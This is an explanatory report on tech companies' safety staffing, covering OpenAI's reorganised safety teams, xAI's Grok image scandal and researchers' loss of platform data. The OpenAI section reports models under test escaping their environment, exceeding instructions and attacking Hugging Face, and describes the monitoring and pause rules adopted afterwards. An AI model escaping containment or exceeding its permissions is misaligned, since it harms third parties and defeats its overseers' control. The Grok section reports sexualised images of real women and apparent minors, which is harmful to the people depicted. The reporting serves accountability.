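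The European Commission faces the same difficulty. In January 2025 Virkkunen said the Commission was in close contact with TikTok about the changes and would take formal enforcement steps if appropriate. In July 2026 it sent TikTok preliminary findings under the DSA, but these concerned the safety of children's accounts, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The Commission objected that children can make their accounts public, and that TikTok can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. An official can check such a setting on a phone, and TikTok could correct it without hiring moderators.

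## OpenAI: repeated reorganisation of its safety teams

OpenAI closed three of its safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. The Financial Times reported that it closed a fourth in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. The teams were far smaller than TikTok's moderation workforce, and OpenAI does not appear to have laid anyone off. Some members resigned, and the company moved others, with their duties, to different teams. OpenAI must have saved little in wages, so the argument is mostly about authority. Critics ask who inside the company can still insist on a safety finding that would delay a product, and how outsiders would know who that is.

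### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 and gave it less than four years to work out how to make smarter-than-human AI systems safe. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power, which mattered because studying how large models go wrong requires training and testing them on many expensive chips.

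Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's public criticism that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which became the best-known complaint about the company. Fortune later found that the team had never received the computing power it was promised, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

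The missing computing power is stronger evidence for Leike's complaint than any resignation statement, because OpenAI had made a specific promise to provide it. But the team lasted only about one of its four planned years, so a defender of OpenAI could argue that the company might have supplied more later. Outsiders could not have checked how much the team received, since only people inside a company can see how it divides its computers among its teams.

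The team's exact size is unclear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained by August. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo said people had left gradually, "individually giving up". His figures are an estimate and don't correspond to any single team. By his count, slightly less than half had left, although Obsolete later wrote "more than half".

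Work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend, continued after the team closed. John Schulman, another founder, led it until August 2024, when he too left to join Anthropic, a rival developer.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared to develop and govern much more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, advised the company's executives and board. He resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

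According to Brundage's farewell message, which Obsolete reproduced, a group of economists that had until recently belonged to the team moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The company distributed the remaining staff among other teams, and Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

His criticism was milder than Leike's. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He said he was leaving partly because the company limited what he could publish, and he planned to start or join a non-profit. OpenAI offered to support his work. The board still lost an adviser whose job was to point out gaps in the company's preparations, and giving his projects to other teams did not replace that advice.

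Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024. The new team was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI described the work as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (quoted in Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). By February 2026 the company had moved the team's seven members to other jobs and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He resigned in July.

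Any project that Brundage handed to Achiam in October 2024 therefore lost its second team within 16 months. Even if a company keeps every employee through such changes, it can lose track of unfinished work, because each new manager has other priorities and may not know why a project began.

### Preparedness and the committees above it

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, worked closer to product launches than the company's other safety teams. It tested whether new models could cause catastrophes. In December 2023 OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, its rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when they appear.

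The Preparedness team often changed leaders, and three of them each held the job for less than a year. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post after about eight months and became what he called an "intern" on a health care team. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, and he held the job for about five months.

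When Candela's move became public in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work, with some testing capabilities and others working on safeguards. The company had placed decisions about risk under a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees whose leader serves for one year. Its head at the time, Sandhini Agarwal, decided which safeguards a model needed.

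A second body, the Safety and Security Committee, advises OpenAI's full board on critical safety decisions. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman and several senior employees among its members. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Of the employees on the original committee, only the head of security and the chief scientist still held similar jobs at OpenAI by April 2025.

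### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the risks it had covered, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the newspaper also quoted an anonymous source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not focused enough.

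OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", a spokesperson said. The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

The two accounts agree that OpenAI divides the work by subject. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which was based on the Financial Times report, makes this point in an update. The outlet also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as head of Preparedness. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications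 of self-improving AI.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI's denial is accurate in substance if the subject leaders still plan their work together and share a budget, but the newspaper's description is closer to the truth if they share only a name and a distant manager. OpenAI's statement did not settle this, since it named no new head of Preparedness and Jain is responsible for safety in general.

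The April 2025 statement also makes it harder to tell how much changed. If several teams already shared the work then, the division reported in July 2026 may have been a smaller change than it appeared from the headlines. Alternatively, OpenAI may have rebuilt a central team under Scandinaro and then broken it up again.

### How many teams OpenAI has closed

News outlets give different totals because they include different teams. The table shows the teams that three of them listed as closed.

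| Team | Lifetime | Gizmodo | The Next Web | Calcalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 2023 to May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2026 (disputed) | No | Yes | Yes |

Gizmodo published its list in July 2026, before the news about Preparedness. It mentioned Brundage's departure but did not count the end of his team. It also guessed that Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment, but Brundage's message shows that Mission Alignment took over projects from AGI Readiness. Together, the three lists contain four teams, or three if OpenAI is right about Preparedness.

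In July 2026, OpenAI combined its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president role, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 11 July 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety side, was leaving. Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, took over his teams, and Jain became interim head of safety systems. None of the lists includes this merger, though it may have given more people a new manager than any of the closures did.

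### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. It was already merging safety with research by then, so the disclosure cannot have prompted that change. The reported end of Preparedness came about ten days after the disclosure.

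On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. "Critical" is a level above "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines it partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised more testing, including by outside organisations.

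The slowdown then spread beyond Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the day the company denied disbanding Preparedness, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models OpenAI planned to release next. The company's largest planned run of that kind remained on hold while researchers gathered more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

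On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the critical level. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, it released the model with stronger safeguards.

Splitting up Preparedness cannot have caused the attack, because the important mistakes came earlier, while the team still had its own head. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed some of the models' unauthorised behaviour about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier.

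It is harder to say whether the division affected what OpenAI did in August. The company's defenders can point out that, only about a week after the reported change, it identified a dangerous capability within days and accepted a delay. But the staff were applying a threshold that OpenAI had written while Preparedness was a single team, and they had just experienced a public failure. House Democrats were also demanding answers about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Under that much scrutiny, OpenAI might have slowed Astra however its teams were organised. The company has not said who made the decision, according to The Next Web.

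### The arguments for and against a separate team

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the summer's changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The main advantage of this approach is speed, because an engineer who finds a weakness while building the model can start fixing it the same day. A separate team has to test the model, write up the results and persuade engineers who did not see the tests to act on them. The Next Web criticised the change but acknowledged that colleagues can file warnings with a separate team and then forget them.

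The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the attack depends on this kind of cooperation. Software monitors the most capable models during much of their training and testing, and alerts safety, security and research staff at once when it detects a probable breach of an important security boundary. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A group that only wrote assessments before each launch could not respond in this way. The rule also makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test kept running after an alert.

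OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. By coincidence, the company promised Superalignment the same percentage, but of a much broader total. The comparison suggests that safety work may get computing power more easily when the company needs that work to run its models than when a research team has to request it. The attack probably also made the extra computing power easier to justify.

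A separate safety team is most useful when engineers cannot fix a problem before the launch. Suppose that two days before a release, the person responsible for cyber risk gets a worrying result that would take two weeks to check. If that person works for the manager in charge of the release, their promotion depends on someone who wants the product out on time. The head of a separate team is not responsible for the launch and can stand by the finding for longer. Regulators, journalists and colleagues also know whom to ask afterwards why the team approved or opposed the release.

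Dividing the work by subject creates another difficulty because some dangers span several subjects. The attack on Hugging Face involved the models' skill at hacking, their willingness to exceed their instructions, and weak security around the tests. A cyber specialist might regard the second as a matter for alignment researchers and the third as one for the security department. OpenAI's answer is that its subject leaders all report to Jain, who can combine their findings. Naming her also gave outsiders someone to hold responsible, but the company did not explain in its statement whether she can stop a release, or who can overrule her if she tries.

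OpenAI's history suggests that the power to block a launch matters more than whether safety staff have their own team. Separation has not given them much power, which weakens the case for it. Superalignment had two prominent leaders and a public promise of resources that it apparently never received. Preparedness had a head and a published set of rules when other staff let the test continue. But the same history gives little support to integrating safety staff into other teams, because a manager who can ignore a separate team can ignore a subordinate even more easily.

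The Next Web proposes judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause before anyone else discovers the problem. OpenAI passed that test with Astra. Announcing a pause in a quiet month, when a competitor was about to release a better model, would be a harder test.

### Safety in the mission statement

OpenAI also removed references to safety from the mission statement in its US tax filings. The form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) transcribes the earlier versions.

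The article states that the word "safely" appeared in every previous filing, but its transcript shows the word only in the 2022 and 2023 filings, which describe AI that "safely benefits humanity". All the filings from 2016 to 2023 contain the phrase "safe AI technology", so the 2024 filing is the first that does not mention safety. It also omits an earlier promise that a need for financial return would not constrain the company.

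Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, sees it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit before safety. He argues that the company's boards will be hard to hold accountable for a goal their mission does not mention. OpenAI says it changed the wording "to serve the same goal", and its website still describes safety as part of the mission.

The edit alone is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because it cut a long statement to one sentence and the old wording had not ensured that the Superalignment team got its computing power. Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger, because critics of a board can quote its stated purpose against it. The new purpose is so broad that directors could defend almost any decision as benefiting humanity.

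### How outsiders learned about the changes

OpenAI itself published most of the detailed information about dangerous capabilities. Because the framework defines its levels in advance, readers could understand how serious the announcement about Astra was. OpenAI's account of the attack also revealed errors that nobody outside the company could have discovered, including the alert of 27 June. The company brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved.

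The company was less open about who made decisions. Its revised framework, published in April 2025, described the Safety Advisory Group but did not name its members. The revision also dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as biological engineering, a change OpenAI did not emphasise. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update overall but said OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

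Reporters usually broke the news of the reorganisations. The Information revealed Mądry's reassignment, Platformer revealed the end of Mission Alignment, and the Financial Times revealed the splitting of Preparedness. Candela announced his own move on LinkedIn, three weeks after making it. Press reports often depend on anonymous sources, and OpenAI sometimes disputes them. In April 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that this was not a very fair description and that its practices remained rigorous.

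Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than the rest of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to the news site Vox in May 2024. The agreements discouraged the people who knew most from speaking, so former employees' silence before then was poor evidence that they had no complaints. Even current staff could lack information. One former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

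David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards, as OpenAI does, "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right that the culture is at fault, moving safety staff between teams will make little difference, for better or worse.

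A few days later OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

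Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not publicly specified what information the researchers shared. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect secrets, particularly about security flaws, and a serious leak could justify dismissal. But METR and similar groups depend on employees who will explain what a document leaves out. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers said they feared that the company's statements about them had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Other non-profits have less access, and OpenAI has subpoenaed some that criticised it.

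In his 2024 farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. An OpenAI employee who receives a call from an outside evaluator now has more reason to doubt that advice, and may answer only in writing, after a lawyer has read the reply.

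## xAI: sexualised images made with Grok and who detected them

From late December 2025 to mid-January 2026, people on X used the AI chatbot Grok to produce millions of sexualised images, many of them altered photographs of real women and some of children. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, made Grok and owned X. Non-profits, journalists and independent researchers measured the scale within weeks, without xAI's help. Much less is publicly known about xAI's safety staff, and most of it comes from leaked documents and former employees.

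### How the images spread

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to anyone's photograph, mention the account and write "put her in a bikini", and the altered picture would appear publicly in the same thread. News reports of such requests date from May 2025. The requests became far more common after xAI introduced a new editing feature, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

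On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days (*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026).

- 28 December: Grok posted a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing. An "apology" that later circulated was text the chatbot generated because a user requested it, and xAI itself stayed silent, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026).
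- 31 December: Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, counted roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it watched, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported.
- 2 January: The non-profit AI Forensics collected its sample. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors.
- 5 January: Ofcom contacted X.
- 6 January: Governments around the world were condemning the images, according to Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.
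- 8 January: X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users. (Futurism dates this to 9 January.)
- 12 January: Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- 14 January: X said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.
- 22 January: The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the New York Times published their estimates.
- 26 January: The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the DSA.

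The first small counts appeared while the production of sexualised images with Grok was still increasing. The two large estimates came out eight days after X announced its main restriction, too late to influence it, but they gave regulators a measure of what had happened.

### The evidence about xAI's safety staff

The team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post (cited in Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If the staffing figure is right, xAI had few safety staff to cut, whereas Twitter had employed hundreds of safety engineers before Musk bought it.

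In the weeks before the episode, three people with safety duties announced on X that they were leaving, according to Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*. One was the head of product safety, another led safety work on post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves), and the third led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. None gave a reason. Intelligibberish is an obscure website, but the announcements were public, so others can check them. Three departures would have emptied a team of two or three, so the documents may have counted only some of the people who worked on safety.

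Former employees gave The Verge a harsher account, with one saying "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The Verge's article, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, quotes a source who said that xAI had let its safety team go and that little safety review remained. These sources are anonymous and may have grievances. "Zero safety" is probably an exaggeration, since Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, did not leave until February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*). Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

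Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has sued the company, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 before a presentation on safety he planned to give its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If he proves this, it will show that someone inside xAI was raising safety problems months before people used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images.

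xAI probably had very few safety staff, but this evidence does not give a reliable number. The last-minute departures cannot explain why Grok would undress people at all, because users were already getting such images in May. In August xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" designed for sexual content, according to TechSpot, so some of the permissiveness was a product decision that a larger team might not have been able to reverse. A shortage of staff is more likely to have affected testing. Anyone could have found this weakness in minutes by uploading a photograph and asking for a bikini, but xAI also needed someone with the authority to delay the feature.

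### The AI Forensics sample

For the AI Forensics study described in *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) gathered 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by subject. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person appeared and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

Someone wore minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud examined 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about ten percentage points either way, so the check could reveal only large mistakes by the software.

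The 53% describes only the 20,000 images collected, which came from the requests of just 8,500 users. The collection was neither a complete record nor a formal random sample. Bouchaud expressly declined to generalise beyond it, and AI Forensics did not use the percentage to estimate a total for X.

### CCDH's estimate of three million

CCDH estimated the total number of sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). An OpenAI model scored how likely each image was to be sexualised, to look like a photograph and to show a minor. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. Researchers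 then checked by hand every image that the model had flagged as likely to show a child.

The model classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised, or 65%, according to the figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. As Grok had posted about 4.62 million images, each one in the sample represented about 231 on X:

12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

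101 × 231 ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

Both results assume that the sample was representative of everything Grok posted and that the total was correct. The true figures could be higher if, for example, posts that X had already deleted were missing. The total at least has independent support. Conger and colleagues got their figure of 4.4 million, which covers a period two days shorter, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X.

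Chance could shift the larger estimate by only about 30,000 images either way, but classifier errors could shift it more. Red Hot Cyber reports that the classifier has an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that are truly sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the classifier finds. Assuming that score applies here, the total would fall to about 2.7 million if every error was a false alarm, or rise to about 3.3 million if every error was a missed image.

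The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The hand check removed adults the model had misclassified as children, but it could not add children the model had missed.

AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes young people in ordinary clothes, so it isn't directly comparable with CCDH's rate of 0.5%. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. At that rate, 4.6 million posts would contain about 7,000 such images instead of 23,000. Different dates and definitions may explain the gap, since CCDH also counted sexual poses, but it is still a reason to treat 23,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Vergnolle's description of "at least" 23,000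 images of child sexual abuse material is therefore too strong.

### How well the counts agree

The New York Times used one AI model to find women among 525,000 images and another to detect whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

| Count | Dates of images | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
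| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

The first two rows differ less than they appear to, because women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the AI Forensics sample (81% of 53%), almost the same as the newspaper's 41%. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. AI Forensics used a Google model, CCDH used an OpenAI model, and the newspaper apparently also used an OpenAI tool to judge sexual content. Because software from two developers gave compatible results, a single faulty classifier is unlikely to explain the finding.

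A fourth researcher, Genevieve Oh, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January and put them at 85% of Grok's images. At that rate, Grok would have made fewer than 200,000 images of all kinds a day. The newspaper's data average almost 490,000 a day, so Oh probably saw only part of the output.

None of these shares measures abuse. CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* noted, and a picture like Musk's own bikini joke would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition. Bouchaud's data offer only indirect evidence that consent was often missing. In that data, 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok were written under someone else's post, but this figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions.

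### xAI's account

X and xAI did not answer the New York Times's questions about the images, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment on CCDH's study. X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity, and that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That policy puts the responsibility on users, which is reasonable when they deliberately evade a safeguard but less so when an ordinary request works at the first attempt.

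Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok. This is consistent with the monitors' counts, because most of the images they recorded showed people in bikinis and similar clothing. His statement also has some support from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which classifies child abuse images for the British authorities. As of 8 January, it had found nothing from Grok on X as clearly illegal as certain images on the dark web, according to Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). But the dark web images were sexualised and topless pictures of girls aged 11 to 13, which forum users boasted of making with Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. IWF analysts said the pictures appeared to come from the tool and would be criminal under British law (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery,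 watchdog says* (2026)).

X's restrictions had an effect. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. The fall began before X announced its ban on revealing images of real people, so the limit to paying users, or a change X did not announce, must explain part of it. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), likewise concludes that even basic safeguards can reduce such abuse. This weakens any argument that xAI could not have prevented the spread of so many of these images. X was less successful at removing existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on the platform.

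### Images made in private

Outside monitors could count Grok's images on X because the account posted them publicly. People could also use Grok's own website and app, where only the user and the company see the result. The January restrictions did not cover these. AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that the website and app could produce much more explicit material than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding sexual images of people who appeared to be minors, and it reported the images to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a trusted flagger.

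Outside researchers may have missed a very large share of Grok's images. Musk said that Grok had generated 5.5 billion images from text prompts in 30 days. At that daily rate, the public posts CCDH sampled would be well under 1% of Grok's output. Musk gave the number while promoting the product, and most of the images may have been harmless. Outsiders cannot estimate the harmful share without the company's records. The IWF found the criminal images only because people posted them on a forum.

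Access to public posts was uneven too. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the German group AlgorithmWatch says that X blocked its research into sexualised images. CIR, however, was able to use posts from 7 January to identify the most prolific abusers. It found at least partial location data for 20 of them, which could help police in countries where making such images is a crime.

### Where the investigations stand

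The fastest official action was to block Grok, which Indonesia did on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access by 1 February, after X or xAI promised or introduced safeguards in at least two of the countries. Formal investigations have taken much longer.

In Britain, Ofcom (2026) called X's January restrictions "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. Its case is against X, and on 3 February Ofcom also explained that the Online Safety Act is limited in how it applies to AI chatbots. In October the regulator moved to the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then X had tightened its age checks for pornography, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. According to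 the same report, Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigations of X and xAI in February.

French prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation, and police searched X's Paris office on 3 February. Musk did not attend a hearing on 20 April, but prosecutors said his absence would not stop their work. Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry in February. Canada's privacy commissioner was the first of the three to finish, and found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

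In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI later that month to demand further safeguards. Several people shown in the images have sued, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. xAI countersued her, arguing that such disputes belong in Texas.

The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week. Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help if the Commission does not enforce the DSA. None of the three annual risk assessments X had published under that law considered Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was part of X's service or closely tied to it, and that the Commission should stop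 platforms from leaving such products out of their assessments. If the Commission agrees, X will have to assess a feature like image editing as a risk of its own platform, and regulators will be able to check the feature against that assessment before outsiders start counting the images it produces.

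## How researchers lost platform data and what European law gives back

The monitors who counted Grok's images needed only public posts. Studying who sees harmful content, or whether a new safety rule works, usually takes far more data than researchers can collect by hand. For years they got much of it free through Twitter's research interface and Meta's CrowdTangle. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. EU law now gives researchers a right to platform data, but by mid-September 2026 national regulators had approved no requests for companies' internal records.

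### What the free tools made possible

Twitter's application programming interface (API) let researchers use software to download tweets in bulk. They could search by keyword and follow what particular accounts posted over time. They used the data in thousands of papers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* (2023).

The psychologist Gordon Pennycook used Twitter to test whether a small prompt could improve what people shared. His team privately messaged users who had linked to unreliable news sites and asked them to judge whether one headline was accurate. The team compared the links these users posted before and after the message and found that the quality of their sources improved. Without such data, researchers might have to survey people about what they would share. Pennycook says in *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*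 (2023) that a survey would not impress the companies able to adopt the idea.

CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, let outsiders follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how many reactions, comments and shares each received. Media Matters, a left-leaning American watchdog, used it to examine the complaint that Facebook censored conservatives. TechCrunch reported that the group found right-leaning pages got considerably more engagement than other pages. This is evidence against wholesale suppression, but it does not rule out bias, because a page can be popular even if restrictions reduce its reach.

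### The end of free access to Twitter

Twitter told researchers in February 2023 that free academic access would end. Musk said scammers and manipulators were abusing the free interface, and a fee of about $100 a month with identity checks would deter them. This reason applies better to the version open to any developer than to the academic one, which required an application.

The new $100 plan covered 10,000 tweets a month. The old academic plan had covered about 10 million, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2023), or 100 million, according to Nieman Lab, so the new plan offered at most a thousandth of the former amount. Larger plans for businesses cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month, which is more than $500,000 a year for the cheapest.

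In April 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and other researchers, said the new limits endangered more than 250 projects. It also expected at least 76 long-term efforts to end, including software that other researchers used.

In September, at Reuters's request, the coalition surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers. The researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies because of Musk's restrictions. Dang reported that most also feared a lawsuit. In notes on a conference talk, the media scholar Axel Bruns describes a survey of 168 research groups in which about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform. The two samples are so similar that they may come from the same survey.

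People whose work had suffered had more reason to answer the survey, so 60% probably overstates the damage among all Twitter researchers. The count of 100 studies is a minimum because it leaves out the studies of anyone who did not take part. Neither number accounts for studies that nobody proposed after 2023 because the data cost too much.

### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

On 14 March 2024 Meta told CrowdTangle's users that the tool would close in five months and directed those who were eligible to its replacement, the Meta Content Library, according to Meta's *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023, later updated). Meta says applicants must belong to a university or another non-profit organisation with research as a primary purpose or core activity, so a reporter at a commercial newspaper does not qualify. Some non-profits also lack access, and Media Matters told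 TechCrunch that it could not use the library.

Researchers apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan. According to Archivarix's third-party guide, *Meta Content Library*, approval typically takes two to six weeks, and research teams have had to pay a monthly fee since 2026 to use the secure environment where they analyse the data.

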